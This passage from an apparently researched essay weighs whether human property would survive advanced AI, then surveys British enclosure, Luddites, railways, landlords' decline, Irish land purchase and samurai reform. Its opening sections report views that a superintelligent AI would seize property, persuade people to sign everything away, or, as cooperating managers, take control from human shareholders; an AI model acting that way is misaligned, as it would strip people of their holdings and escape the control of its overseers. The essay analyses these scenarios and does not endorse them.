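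Simon Lermen, whose post started the LessWrong argument about owning galaxies, reaches a similar conclusion, but he thinks the AI itself, rather than a government, will take what it wants. In his view, human survival is fragile once a much more capable AI exists, and property is even more fragile because it consists of entries in databases that people already ignore when it suits them. He asks whether a chief executive who controlled a superintelligent AI would step down because his board had the legal right to dismiss him. His historical example is the Aztecs, who had gold but weaker weapons than the Spanish.

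Lermen also thinks an AI that formally respected contracts could persuade people to sign away everything they own. If there were many AIs, they might well agree to respect one another's holdings, but humans would not be party to the agreement. An AI that cared about everyone's interests would not help shareholders much either, because it would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived.

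Eliezer Yudkowsky's crayon note and Oliver Habryka's doubts about the historical record follow the same line of thought. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, finds it odd to imagine that AI with such fantastic abilities would still be under human control and governed by the property law of 2025.

Kulveit (2026), in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, traces the mistake to how economists build models. They reduce a complicated reality to something like ten numbers and a few equations, and all the hard thinking goes into choosing what to keep. When they model a world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), they tend to change the numbers and keep today's structure. Kulveit thinks a reader who relies on these models ends up more confused than one who admits not knowing. Property illustrates his point, because a model that includes income from capital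 already assumes that somebody will enforce the claim to it.

He has also mocked the thinking of people who see that their labour will lose its value but trust that their AI shares may be "worth galaxies". Mowshowitz argues against Trammell and Patel that humans' share of capital, their share of useful capacity for violence, the effectiveness of their threats and their control of the state all go to zero. If that is right, human owners cannot count on the state to make up for their lost economic power, because they would lose control of it too.

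Kulveit's complaint about oversimplified models also applies to pessimists. Borretti's pyramid, for example, has only three layers. Lermen's argument, taken alone, implies far more seizures than have occurred. Luxembourg is one of the richest countries per head and could not defend itself against any of its neighbours. Germany occupied it in both world wars, but nobody has invaded it since. Weakness makes seizure possible but does not explain when it happens.

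Two readers of Lermen's post suggested why property rights might still be respected. One cited the economists Harold Demsetz and Mancur Olson, who argued that people often adopt property rights to avoid constant fighting. This helps human owners only if the AIs would lose something by fighting them. The other reader thought it more than 90% likely that a superintelligent AI would ignore property rights, but could imagine a company's board, in control of an obedient AI, dividing the gains by shareholding because that rule was easy to agree on. Lermen replied that control would lie with an inner circle, probably a very small one. His view seems more likely, since people who had just gained that much power would have little reason to share it with absent shareholders.

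### Losing ground while keeping everything

In a 2024 essay, Beren Millidge assumes peace and respect for contracts, but thinks humans' share of capital would probably dwindle even if they owned all of it when the transformation began. He bases his reasons on how he believes the landed aristocracy lost its place to industry. The history of the British aristocracy is more complicated than his account, but the mechanisms he proposes can be judged separately.

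He starts by noting that capital changes form. For centuries it was mostly farmland, but the fastest-growing fortunes of the Industrial Revolution came from factories, mines and railways. A lord with 5,000 acres of the old economy's best asset might have owned none of the new ones. After transformative AI, the new assets might be computing power, AI systems or something nobody has thought of yet, and switching into them has a cost.

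Millidge argues that an index fund, which holds shares in all the large listed companies, may not protect today's investors from this, because much of the growth in an upheaval happens in firms that are not yet listed. Many of these firms hardly need outsiders' money. An early industrialist could borrow enough for one mill and build the next from its profits, leaving even a willing landowner nothing to invest in.

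Owners also fail to charge newcomers the full value of what they supply. Suppose a field lets a farmer earn £40 a year above his living costs. Harvests are fairly predictable, so the landlord knows this and can set the rent close to £40. A cotton manufacturer could earn £400 on the same field. The landlord knows nothing about cotton, and other landlords nearby also offer sites, so the rent ends up at £60. The manufacturer keeps £340 and invests it. Millidge expects AIs that trade on their own account to build up capital in the same way, by knowing more than the humans who finance them.

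Wealth that passes to newcomers then earns a return of its own, so the loss to existing owners compounds. Finally, shareholders have little control over their companies' managers, who know the business better and care about it more than someone who owns a small stake in five hundred firms. If the managers are AIs that think faster than their shareholders and cooperate easily with each other, humans could lose practical control long before they lose their majority of the shares.

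Millidge does not expect this to make people poor. He says a moderately rich person with a country house today probably lives better than a powerful lord did several centuries ago, and he thinks humans could become better off in the same way while their share of the economy shrinks towards nothing. He also expects political power to outlast economic power, so governments could keep distributing part of the surplus.

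### How large the leak has to be

Millidge writes that holding on to a growing economy is "essentially mathematically impossible" unless the incumbents capture all of the growth. How quickly their share shrinks depends on how much of the growth goes to others. Suppose incumbents own everything at the start and capture a fraction *c* of the growth on their capital, while newcomers keep all the growth on theirs. Each time the economy doubles, the incumbents' wealth is multiplied by 1 + *c* and total wealth by 2, so the incumbents' share is multiplied by (1 + *c*)/2.

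| Incumbents capture | Doublings until their share halves | Share left after ten doublings | Their wealth after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 138 | 95% | 974 times as large |
| 90% | 13.5 | 60% | 613 times as large |
| 75% | 5.2 | 26% | 269 times as large |
| 50% | 2.4 | 6% | 58 times as large |

In these figures, the leak occurs once per doubling. If it occurred continuously, the share would halve after 100 doublings at 99% capture and after 2 at 50%, so the results would change little.

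A 1% leak, Millidge's own example, is therefore harmless for any period worth planning for. At 3% growth a year, 138 doublings take about 3,200 years. They would make the economy about 10^41 times its present size, which limits on energy alone might rule out. The Sun gives off about 2 × 10^13 times as much power as humanity now uses, which is only 44 doublings. If the economy grew in step with its energy use until it used all of the Sun's output, incumbents with a 1% leak would still own 80% of the economy.

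If incumbents capture 50% of new value, Millidge is right that their share shrinks. It halves in about 56 years at 3% growth, and in little more than six years at 30%. He thinks incumbents today probably capture less than half, but he offers no measurement.

Even a good measurement of today's leak might not apply after AI. Much of what investors now fail to capture goes to people with rare skills, such as founders and star engineers, and Millidge himself says that industrialists could negotiate good terms because they were so few. But an AI with a founder's talent can be copied, and *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* makes the same point about researchers. If the copies work for whoever owns the computers, the leak could shrink just as growth speeds up.

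It also matters who gains the share that existing owners lose. When a young founder becomes richer than an old family, humans as a group still own as much as before. Their collective share falls only if AIs can own things, or can control them so completely that human title means nothing. Millidge sees little direct commercial reason to build AIs that act for themselves, but he thinks they could still come about through mistakes, malice or a gradual grant of autonomy, and he would try to prevent them. Assadi wants to give AIs property to make human property safer, so he would deliberately let some of the human share pass to AIs.

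### Where the views part

Some people expect ownership to hold, some expect it to be seized, and others expect it to be diluted. They disagree on six questions that past upheavals can help to answer.

1. **Whose rights does a transformation honour?** Talk of property "surviving" usually means written titles such as shares. Most people rely more on wages, pensions or public benefits, and an upheaval could respect every title while wiping out claims that rest on custom or political promises.
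2. **Do owners lose their property once nobody needs them?** Borretti thinks they do as soon as a war gives the state a reason. Assadi thinks they can keep it if the strong expect to become idle owners themselves.
3. **What decides whether owners get paid?** The price may depend on the law, or on what the owners can still threaten when the bargaining starts.
4. **Does seizure hurt the seizer?** Past seizures often destroyed a great deal of wealth. If most of the damage came from frightened people working less, obedient machines would remove it. If it came from officials running things badly, the outcome depends on whether AIs would run them better.
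5. **Does protection reach across a legal divide?** *Give AIs a stake in the future* hopes to bring AIs into human law by making it worth their while. Lermen expects them to have a system of their own, with humans outside it.
6. **Does a claim that survives keep its worth?** Inflation or dilution can empty a claim that every court still recognises.

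## Whose property survived industrialisation in Britain

Britain industrialised between about 1750 and 1850 without a revolution at home, and much of its old landed class was still rich at the end, so people who expect property to survive AI often cite it as a precedent. In the same century, however, Parliament abolished or redefined property rights thousands of times, and labourers who grazed cows on common land fared much worse from these changes than the dukes who owned the land beside it.

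### The settlement of 1688

In 1688 William of Orange drove James II from the English throne, and Parliament became the stronger partner in government. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) argues that this change made property secure and so helped prepare the way for growth.

Lending to the earlier Stuart kings had been a bad investment. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. At the end of the year he paid the interest but made the lenders renew the loan. They then received no interest for several years, and the Crown repaid them only in 1628.

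A king who hopes to borrow again has some reason to repay, but North and Weingast point out that this reason is too weak when he is fighting a desperate war or has found other lenders. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, after Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale. After 1688 the king needed the consent of Parliament, which represented people with wealth, to change the terms of a loan. Parliament also set aside particular taxes to pay the interest.

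Lenders responded by lending the government much more money, and its debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in the 1730s. North and Weingast take this as a sign that private property in general had become safer.

The economic historian Gregory Clark tested that claim using returns on land. If buyers fear that the Crown may take a farm, they pay less for it, so the rent is a higher percentage of the price. A farm that brings in £100 a year sells for £2,000 if buyers want a 5% return, and for £2,500 if they feel safe enough to accept 4%. If 1688 had made owners much safer, returns on land should have dropped soon afterwards, but Clark found no such drop. Bogart and Richardson's *Adaptable Property Rights* summarises his view that English property had been secure for centuries and that the Crown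 took it only in exceptional cases such as rebellion.

Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found no sharp break in the interest on government debt either. Rates stayed high and unsteady for decades and tended to rise in wartime. North and Weingast's own figures partly support this, since the government was still paying 6.25% in 1707 and 5% in 1721.

*Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (Cox 2012) defends 1688 on narrower grounds. Cox thinks the Stuarts had threatened Parliament's rights more than their subjects' property. After 1688, Parliament granted most taxes only for short periods, so it could soon cut off a king it distrusted. Cox calculates that it could threaten to withhold about 7% of James II's income in this way and 69% of William's. This power made members willing to vote the king far more money, and by 1700 tax receipts were three times their average under the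 restored Stuarts.

For taxpayers this was an odd kind of security, and the historian Patrick O'Brien argues that the revolution weakened property rights. Cox's version seems to fit the evidence best. In 1688 owners gained a legislature that they trusted and that was strong enough to take property from anyone, but they did not suddenly become safe.

### A Parliament that rewrote property

*Property rights and the Industrial Revolution* (2013) quotes an article by the historian Julian Hoppit, who argues that property became more vulnerable after 1688 because Parliament now met every year and had more authority over property than earlier kings had. Parliament abolished the hereditary courts of Scottish landowners in 1747 and later ended property in slaves, compensating the owners both times. Hoppit thinks the economy gained less from owners' security than from effective ways of moving property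 to people who would use it better.

Bogart and Richardson found that more than half of the acts Parliament passed between 1700 and 1830 reorganised rights to land or resources. These acts mainly dealt with family estates, public works such as roads, and the enclosure of common land.

Estate acts freed landowners from restrictions that their ancestors had placed on the land. Much of England's land was under strict settlement, which stopped the current holder from selling, mortgaging or giving long leases, so that the estate would reach the next heir whole. In 1697 Zenobia Hough had a buyer for some houses, fields and a water mill near Manchester, but she could not sell because the settlement gave her husband the management of the property, and he had been missing for 14 years. Works in Progress' *The secret cause of the industrial revolution* describes her case and counts 3,233 estate acts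 between 1689 and 1830. Heirs, creditors and distant relatives could all object to an estate bill, so anyone with a recorded interest was unlikely to lose it without being heard.

Turnpike acts let local landowners and merchants form a trust to take over a road, improve it and charge tolls. The tolls overrode townsmen's old right to travel free, which was set out in borough charters and Magna Carta. A trust that needed part of a field had to offer the owner a price. If he refused, a commission could force him to sell at a price it thought fair. Reynolds, in *Before Eminent Domain*, finds that communities across western Europe had taken land with compensation since the early Middle Ages. By the eighteenth century, the jurist William Blackstone described reasonable compensation as a condition of any such taking, according to the Australian Law Reform Commission's *The common law and private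 property*.

Bogart and Richardson (2010), in *Property Rights and Parliament in Industrializing Britain*, tested whether Parliament responded to demand for changes in property rights. When real interest rates fell and improvements became cheaper to finance, Parliament passed more acts that reorganised property. Acts that went through similar procedures but did not affect land, such as those granting foreigners citizenship, did not follow this pattern. They conclude that Parliament readily granted new property rights to people who asked for them.

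But petitioners had to pay fees to the clerks and usually hired an agent, whose bill came to between half and four-fifths of the total cost. *"To destroy the settlement of estate"?* (2019) examined a random sample of 65 estate acts from 1660 to 1702 and found that they mainly served members of Parliament and their families, although access widened after 1688. A legislature can respond quickly to petitions and still receive very few from people who own nothing.

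### One enclosure, from petition to award

In 1750 more than a third of English parishes had land that nobody held as private property in the modern sense, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution. A farmer in such a parish owned strips scattered across two or three huge open fields. After the harvest the villagers' animals grazed over everyone's strips. Local people could also pasture a cow, cut turf or furze for fuel and dig clay on the commons beyond the fields. Many of these rights were customary.

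Before Parliament began authorising enclosures, turning a whole parish into separate private farms required every landowner's agreement. *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) describes the procedure that replaced this requirement.

A parliamentary enclosure began with talks among the larger landowners, who hired a lawyer to draft a bill. They fixed a notice to the church door on three summer Sundays and sent Parliament a petition with a list of the parish's landowners. The list gave the value of each owner's holding and whether the owner consented, dissented or was neutral.

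Parliament weighed consent to enclosure by the value of the land each owner held. There was no official threshold until 1836, but the usual figure was three-quarters or four-fifths. If a squire's land was worth £750 a year and fifty smallholders each had land worth £5 a year, the squire owned three-quarters of the value and could meet the lower threshold even if all fifty objected. A labourer who rented his cottage and lived partly off the common was not counted.

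A committee of MPs, most of them from the area, then checked the bill against Parliament's rules and usually decided whether it passed. If it did, commissioners named in the bill, normally three, took charge of the parish. They had a surveyor map it and held meetings where people came to prove their claims. Anyone who disagreed with a decision could appeal to the courts. Finally, the commissioners published their award, which divided the land into compact blocks and ended the common rights. At Kingston Deverill in Wiltshire, the process took just over three years, from June 1782 to August 1785.

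What villagers got depended on what they could prove and in whose name:

| Villager | What the award usually gave |
|---|---|
| Lord of the manor | A share of the waste land, on top of a block in place of his strips |
| Owner of the tithe, a tenth of the harvest | Land in exchange for giving up the tithe |
| Freeholder with strips | A compact block, and a share of the bill |
| Owner of a cottage with a common right attached | A small plot, and a share of the bill |
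| Tenant of that cottage | Nothing, because the plot went to the landlord |
| Household that used the common by habit | Nothing, or a share in a plot set aside for the poor |

Enclosure cost at least £12 an acre on average, including lawyers, the survey, and new roads and fences. A man with 20 acres therefore faced a bill of £240, almost five times what such a farm earned in a year. If he borrowed the money at 5%, the legal maximum, he owed £12 a year in interest. If his land had been worth £1 an acre in rent, a rise of a quarter after enclosure would bring in an extra £5 a year, less than the interest, while a doubling would bring in an extra £20. Either way he had to find the money at once, and many small owners sold.

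The number of small landowners fell by 21% in one group of Northamptonshire parishes after enclosure, but did not change in parishes that stayed open. Heldring and his co-authors cite this finding from earlier research in a summary for the Cato Institute. At Barton-upon-Humber in Lincolnshire, three families owned 63% of the parish when the enclosure commissioners had finished.

### What enclosure did to harvests and to inequality

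The effect of enclosure is hard to measure because the parishes that chose it differed from the others beforehand. Many places had already fenced most of their land by private agreement and had little left to gain. A simple comparison of enclosed with unenclosed parishes would understate the benefit to a parish that still farmed in strips.

Heldring and colleagues get round this by using parishes' luck in which MPs considered their petitions, since some committees were stricter about the rules than others. Neighbouring parishes would probably have faced much the same MPs in committee, so the researchers worked out how often petitions from places near each parish had succeeded. A parish in the area of a lenient committee was more likely to get its enclosure act, for reasons that presumably had little to do with its soil. The researchers had farm data for 3,641 parishes, of which 1,163 had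 enclosed by act of Parliament.

By about 1830, enclosure had raised wheat yields by an estimated 45%. It had also raised the Gini coefficient for the value of land plots, a measure of inequality, by an estimated 22 percentage points, compared with a parish average of 0.74.

The 45% estimate applies to parishes on the margin of enclosing through Parliament. For an average parish, the estimate is about 10%. A separate comparison of the same plots before and after enclosure shows that rents rose by about 25%. The economic historian Robert Allen compared 231 farms visited by a traveller in the 1760s and found no significant difference in productivity, though nobody knows how the traveller picked the farms. Enclosure probably increased output, by an amount that varied a great deal from place to place.

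The inequality figure may miss the largest losses because it is based on the distribution of plot values. Someone who had grazed a cow for thirty years without owning a plot was not in that distribution before or after enclosure.

### What the commoners lost

The historian J. M. Neeson studied those people, mostly in Northamptonshire. *Enclosing England*, in First Things, quotes her conclusion that enclosure "struck at the roots of the economy of multiple occupations". A family that earned some wages at harvest, kept a cow, gathered fuel and did a little craft work could get by if any one of these failed, but without the common it depended on whoever would hire the father.

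Jane Humphries, an economic historian, estimated that the milk from one cow could be worth about half a farm labourer's wage. Women and children did most of the work of tending cows, collecting fuel and gleaning leftover grain, so enclosure took away their own source of livelihood and made them more dependent on a man's earnings.

Other historians think this account applies to too few people. Leigh Shaw-Taylor found that by the late eighteenth century most labourers in the lowland parishes he examined had no common rights and kept no cow. If he is right, many families had already lost access to the common before enclosure, often because they could not afford an animal or a cottage with rights attached. Enclosure itself would then have caused a smaller loss, though a heavy one for families who still used the common.

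Works in Progress argues that nearly everyone came out of enclosure with more valuable holdings than before. That may well be true of people who had holdings, but it leaves out those who had none. Karl Marx was wrong in a different way when he called enclosure robbery, since most historians now find little corruption in it and some praise the commissioners for their care. The commissioners were scrupulous about every claim the law recognised, but a tenant who kept a cow behind a cottage had no such claim, because the law recognised only the landlord's title.

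### Craft rights and machines

Craft workers also had claims that they thought of as property. A statute of 1563 barred anyone from practising many of England's trades without a seven-year apprenticeship. Parents often paid a master to take their son, who then worked for years for little more than his keep. In return, he could later exclude untrained competitors. He could not sell this right, but petitioners described their skill as a kind of property that deserved as much legal protection as land.

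Parliament removed these protections in stages, without compensating anyone. In 1809 it repealed the old laws that regulated the woollen trade, some of which restricted machinery. In 1813 it ended magistrates' power to set wages, and in 1814 it repealed the apprenticeship clauses. Petitions to keep the clauses had gathered about 300,000 signatures, against some 2,000 for repeal.

There was a respectable case for repealing the apprenticeship laws. Adam Smith had argued in 1776 that a man's labour was his most sacred property, and that these laws robbed poor men who had never served an apprenticeship. Repeal opened trades to people who had been shut out of them. But there was also a respectable case for abolishing many property rights whose owners Parliament did compensate. Tithe owners, for example, took a tenth of their neighbours' crops without growing any of them, and they received land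 in exchange for giving up that right.

The state, by contrast, protected machines. In 1811 framework knitters in Nottinghamshire, who called themselves followers of a mythical Ned Ludd, began to smash stocking frames. Many rented the frames they worked on. They complained mostly about employers who cut rates, hired untrained workers and turned out shoddy stockings, so they were defending customs that Parliament was dismantling. The Frame Breaking Act of 1812 made frame-breaking a capital crime. The government sent about 12,000 troops into the disturbed counties, and in January 1813 the authorities at York hanged seventeen men for murder, robbery and an attack on a mill.

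The state spent heavily to protect hosiers' title to their frames while cancelling knitters' customary claims about who could work them and on what terms. Knitters had very little to bargain with because employers could find untrained workers, unions were illegal under the Combination Acts until 1824, and few working men could vote.

### Paying for the railways

Railway builders had to cross the land of hundreds of owners, any of whom could have blocked the line by refusing to sell. So each company obtained an act of Parliament that allowed it to force owners to sell. *An introduction to compulsory purchase powers for development and infrastructure schemes* dates the first major law to regularise this practice to 1845. Under that law, an owner who rejected the company's offer could have an arbitrator or a jury set the price. He was entitled to the value of the land, and to damages if the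 line cut his farm in two.

The law guaranteed landowners a fair price, but many got far more, and some used political leverage to get a multiple of it. A company needed its act before it could force anyone to sell, and a peer or a well-connected squire could delay or block the bill, so companies bought off such people in advance. In the 1830s the Eastern Counties Railway agreed to pay Lord Petre £120,000 to cross his estate in Essex, far more than the land was worth for farming.

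The poor fared worse on the same routes. Railway companies preferred to reach the centre of London by knocking down slums, where land was cheap and a few landlords owned whole streets. The historian H. J. Dyos counted about 76,000 people displaced by railway schemes in London between 1853 and 1901. Landlords received the value of their houses, but most of their tenants rented by the week. A landlord could end a weekly tenancy with a few days' notice, so these tenants had almost nothing for the law to compensate.

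### Was it title, or was it the vote?

The cases of the cottage tenant, the apprenticed knitter and Lord Petre suggest that written titles held by people with votes survived industrialisation and customary claims did not. Several other cases fit this pattern badly.

After the South Sea Company's shares collapsed in 1720, Parliament confiscated most of its directors' fortunes by a special act. One director, the grandfather of the historian Edward Gibbon, declared an estate of about £106,000 and kept £10,000. The directors were rich, had good title to their property, and in some cases sat in Parliament themselves, but thousands of other property owners had lost money and wanted somebody to pay. Written title may offer little protection to a small group of owners when other owners are angry at them.

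Owners also did not need the vote to keep their property. Widows, unmarried women and children with land could not vote, yet commissioners gave them their plots and railway companies paid them. Fewer than one person in ten had the vote. It seems to have been enough that voters and MPs held the same kind of property, so any rule that took a widow's field could have taken theirs too. Small freeholders, though, often had both a title and a vote in county elections, and still lost their land because they could not pay for the fences.

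Customary rights could also survive if their defenders had money. In the 1870s the City of London Corporation, which owned land with grazing rights in Epping Forest, sued the landowners who had been fencing the forest in. It won, and the forest remains open today. Villagers in many other places had earlier held similar rights but could rarely afford to take a lord of the manor to court.

Parliament usually provided compensation for a claim when it had an identifiable owner who could take part in the proceedings, and when people like the legislators held similar claims. A written title helped with both. It gave owners a hearing and normally compensation, but not the right to refuse a sale, for example when a railway needed their land. Because title, wealth and votes mostly belonged to the same people, the British record cannot show how much each alone would have protected an owner.

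### Workers' later gains

One could object that workers did well out of industrialisation in the end. Parliament gave the vote to many working men in the towns in 1867 and to farm labourers in 1884. It gave unions firm legal standing in the 1870s, and the first state pensions followed in 1909. By then wages were far higher than in 1800, and an ordinary family could buy things that common land had never supplied.

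All of this is strong evidence against the idea that losing customary rights condemned Britain's workers to permanent poverty. But workers won these new claims through new leverage, in strikes and at elections, and nobody gave back the commons or compensated them for the lost apprenticeships.

The gains also came too late for most of those who had lost by the change. A knitter who finished his apprenticeship at 21 in 1814, when Parliament repealed the law requiring one, would have been 74 when town workers got the vote. A labourer who lost his grazing at 25 in 1790 would have been 119 when rural workers got it.

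## What became of owners who were no longer needed

Borretti and Assadi disagree about whether owners who are no longer needed can keep their property. Britain's landlords and Japan's samurai provide some evidence. Both groups had governed their countries and led their armies, but lost those roles as a class between about 1870 and 1920. Many of the landlords stayed rich, but most of the samurai did not, even though their government paid them for what it took.

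### The landlords' decline, cause by cause

In the 1870s about 360 people with more than 10,000 acres each owned roughly a quarter of England. Men of this class dominated Parliament, ran the counties as unpaid magistrates and bought their sons commissions in the army. Three reforms weakened their hold on these positions without taking any of their land. The government abolished the sale of commissions in 1871 and compensated the officers who had bought them. From 1872 a secret ballot let tenants vote against their landlords without fear of eviction, and from 1889 elected councils ran the counties.

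American wheat was the first thing to reduce the landlords' incomes. Railways and steamships cut the cost of moving a ton of grain from Chicago to Liverpool from £3 7s in 1873 to £1 4s in 1884. In England a quarter of wheat (eight bushels) sold for about 57 shillings in 1877 and 23 in 1894. Germany and France protected their farmers with tariffs, but British landowners could not get the same protection because voters in the towns wanted cheap bread.

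Farmers who earned less could not pay the old rents. By the mid-1890s rents had fallen by about a quarter on average, and by some two-fifths in the wheat counties of the south-east. Owners who had fixed payments to make lost a larger share of their income. If an estate brought in £10,000 a year and owed £4,000 of it in mortgage interest and allowances to widows and younger children, a one-quarter fall in rents would cut the owner's own income from £6,000 to £3,500, or by 42%.

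In 1894 a Liberal government introduced estate duty, a tax on everything a person left at death. The top rate was 8%, for estates over £1 million. It rose to 40% in 1919, 65% during the Second World War and 80% after it. An estate taxed at 8% on two successive deaths kept 85% of its value, but at 40% it kept only 36%. An owner could avoid the duty by giving the estate to his heir early enough, though Parliament gradually raised how long he had to survive the gift from one year to seven.

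Until 1911 the House of Lords, where the great landowners sat by inheritance, could block any of this. In 1909 it rejected a budget that contained new taxes on land and high incomes. David Lloyd George, the minister responsible, asked why the country should defer to five hundred men "chosen accidentally from among the unemployed". After two elections, the Parliament Act of 1911 took away the Lords' power to stop money bills and limited their power to delay most other bills to about two years.

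Then many landlords sold. Tenants had made good money during the First World War while rents lagged behind, so they could afford to buy their farms. In 1920 the Duke of Rutland sold some 28,000 acres, about half of his Belvoir estate, for around £1.5 million. The historian F. M. L. Thompson estimated that a quarter of England changed hands in the four years after the war. John Beckett and Michael Turner later argued that the true figure was much lower, but farmers' share of the farmland in England and Wales still rose from about 11% in 1914 to 36% in 1927.

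A landlord who sold his land lost his hold over the district, but he could gain a higher income. Thompson found that in the 1920s land returned about 3% a year and securities 7% or 8%. At those rates, £1.5 million would bring in £45,000 a year as land and at least £105,000 as securities.

### Ruined or overtaken

According to Thomas Piketty's figures, Britain's farmland was worth about four years of national income in 1700, more than half of the country's capital. That share had fallen to under a tenth by 1910 and is less than 2% today.

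Landowners also became a smaller share of the very rich. David Cannadine, drawing on William Rubinstein's work on the fortunes people left at death, reports that landowners made up 88% of the millionaires who died between 1809 and 1879 but only 33% of those who died between 1880 and 1914. Their share could have fallen without any landowner becoming poorer, through the process of dilution that Millidge had in mind. For example, if nine landowners and one manufacturer have a million pounds each, and seventeen more manufacturers then reach a million, the landowners' share of the group falls from 90% to 33%.

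*A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2024) uses probate records, which give the value of what people leave at death, to test whether landowners also lost wealth outright. It finds that hereditary peers' wealth had no link to the price of farmland and began to decline only after the First World War. Their earlier article, *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), dates the start of serious decline to the Second World War. They write in The Conversation that the average peer left over £20 million in today's money in the early twentieth century, and later about £5 million.

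These records are weak evidence about the farming slump, because they leave out land under family settlements, which was often the bulk of an old estate. They also miss money that families hid. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth* cites an estimate by the economist Neil Cummins that hidden wealth accounts for 20–32% of the apparent decline among the richest Britons up to 1992. The actual fall was therefore probably smaller than the recorded fall to £5 million.

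From the 1880s governments gave many peerages to businessmen, who were much richer than the landed peers. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth* finds that the business families then lost more than the landed families, until the gap between the two groups disappeared. If landlords had declined because they were no longer needed, the business families should have fared better. Both groups' share of wealth was falling, along with that of the rest of the rich. Facundo Alvaredo, Anthony Atkinson and Salvatore Morelli estimate that the wealthiest 1% of people in Britain owned around 70% of all wealth in 1900 and less than 20% in the 1980s.

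This counts against the idea that landlords lost their wealth because they lost their function. It isn't conclusive, since an industrialist's heir, such as a tobacco manufacturer's grandson, could be as idle as a landlord. High taxes and two wars affected both groups.

Peers' wealth has recovered since the 1980s, and the average peer now leaves about as much at death, in real terms, as a Victorian peer did. But British output per head has grown more than fivefold since Victorian times, so peers are much less rich relative to everyone else.

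Peers and gentry also still own about 30% of England, according to Guy Shrubsole's *Who Owns England?* (2019), which draws on maps, company records and land registers. The figure is approximate because many old estates have never sold their land and so never had to register it. But if farmland is under 2% of national wealth, 30% of it is worth less than 0.6% of that wealth. The families who did best also had other assets, such as the Grosvenors, dukes of Westminster, whose fields on the edge of London became Mayfair and Belgravia.

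### Five generations of rare surnames

Peers are a small and unusual group. Clark and Cummins (2015), in *Intergenerational wealth mobility in England, 1858-2012*, followed 18,869 people with rare surnames to see how long wealth lasts in families. They chose surnames held by no more than 40 people in 1881, so that people who shared one were often related. They sorted the surnames by how much their holders left at death between 1858 and 1887, then compared what later holders left, up to 2012.

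They measured persistence with an elasticity, which works on ratios. If a family is 100 times as rich as the average and the elasticity is 0.72, the next generation will be 100^0.72, or about 28, times as rich. An elasticity of 0 would mean that wealthy parents gave their children no advantage, and an elasticity of 1 would mean that the advantage never faded.

Comparing fathers directly with their own children gave an elasticity of 0.43 to 0.50. Comparing whole surname groups gave 0.70 to 0.75. The difference looks small but matters a great deal over a century:

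| Generations later | Times average wealth, at 0.43 | Times average wealth, at 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 7.2 | 28 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 11 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 3.4 |

Clark and Cummins explain the gap by treating wealth at death as the sum of luck and a family's lasting standing. A father who dies rich after one good investment may leave children of ordinary prospects, so comparing one father with one child makes inheritance look weak. Across hundreds of people with the same group of surnames, good and bad luck cancel out.

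They tested this explanation on earlier generations. If 0.43 were the true rate, the elasticity between grandfathers and grandchildren should be 0.43 × 0.43, or about 0.18. Their model predicts 0.31, and they found 0.29. For great-grandfathers, multiplying by 0.43 again gives 0.08, while their model predicts 0.23, and they found 0.26.

The holders of the richest surnames in 1858–87 left estates worth more than 180 times the average. People with those surnames who died between 1999 and 2011 still left 3.6 times the average. The top rate of inheritance tax rose from about 4% for the first generation to an average of 69% for those who died between 1960 and 1993, yet the surname groups moved towards the average no faster.

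This is strong evidence that families can stay well off for a very long time, but weaker evidence that they can keep their property that long. The families with rich surnames included bankers and merchants, and Clark and Cummins think they passed on a general "social competence" more than assets. An heir who lost the estate could still go to a good school and become a barrister. Wealth he earned at the bar would count as persistence in their figures, although none of it came from the old property. Not every heir did well, and by the fourth generation the average for the rich surnames had dropped below the 80th percentile of wealth.

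### Ireland, where the state bought the landlords out

Irish landlords were in a much weaker position than English ones. Many were Protestants whose ancestors had received land confiscated from Catholics, and some lived in England and did little for their estates except collect rent. In 1870 only about 3% of Irish farmers owned their farms. During the slump of 1879 tenants formed the Land League, which organised rent strikes and boycotts of anyone who took an evicted family's farm.

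Parliament first limited what Irish landlords could do with their property. An 1881 act let special courts set rents, which they commonly cut by about a fifth. Parliament then lent tenants the money to buy the land. Under the Wyndham Act of 1903, tenants repaid their loans at 3.25% a year over 68½ years, and the Treasury paid landlords a 12% bonus on top of the price.

Cheap government credit could satisfy both landlord and tenant. Suppose a tenant paid £20 a year in rent and agreed to buy at 22 years' rent, or £440. He then repaid £14.30 a year, less than his old rent. The landlord received the £440 plus a bonus of £52.80. If he invested the total at 3.5%, he earned about £17 a year and no longer had to pay an agent or face threats of being shot. By 1916 about 64% of Irish farmers owned their land or were buying it.

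The landlords were not needed in Ireland, and most of their neighbours wanted them gone. They got a good price for their land because they still had influence in London. They sat in the House of Lords, the Conservative government of 1903 was friendly to them, and English landowners did not want Parliament to set a precedent for taking land without payment. Ministers also hoped that farmers who owned their land would lose interest in self-government, but they did not.

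Irish landlords who sold early did best. Those who sold under the Wyndham Act of 1903 were paid in cash. Between 1920 and 1923 republicans burned nearly 300 country houses, and in 1923 the new Irish state made the remaining landlords sell on poorer terms. In 1932 the state stopped sending Britain the farmers' repayments on their land-purchase loans. The British Treasury bore the loss, since the Wyndham Act sellers had been paid long before.

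### Turning samurai stipends into bonds

The samurai were a hereditary class of warriors who had become officials during two centuries of peace. Most owned no land. They lived on inherited stipends, measured in rice, which their lords paid out of taxes on farmers. There were about 400,000 samurai households, nearly 5% of the population (Yamada 2021, *Making reform and stability compatible with each other*). In 1868 a group of mostly low-ranking samurai overthrew the shogun, Japan's military ruler, in the name of the emperor.

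The new government dealt with the lords first. It abolished their domains in 1871, and all of them gave way peacefully. The government let them keep their private fortunes, gave them pensions and made them peers. Many were probably relieved, since more than three-quarters of the domains had debts larger than a year's revenue.

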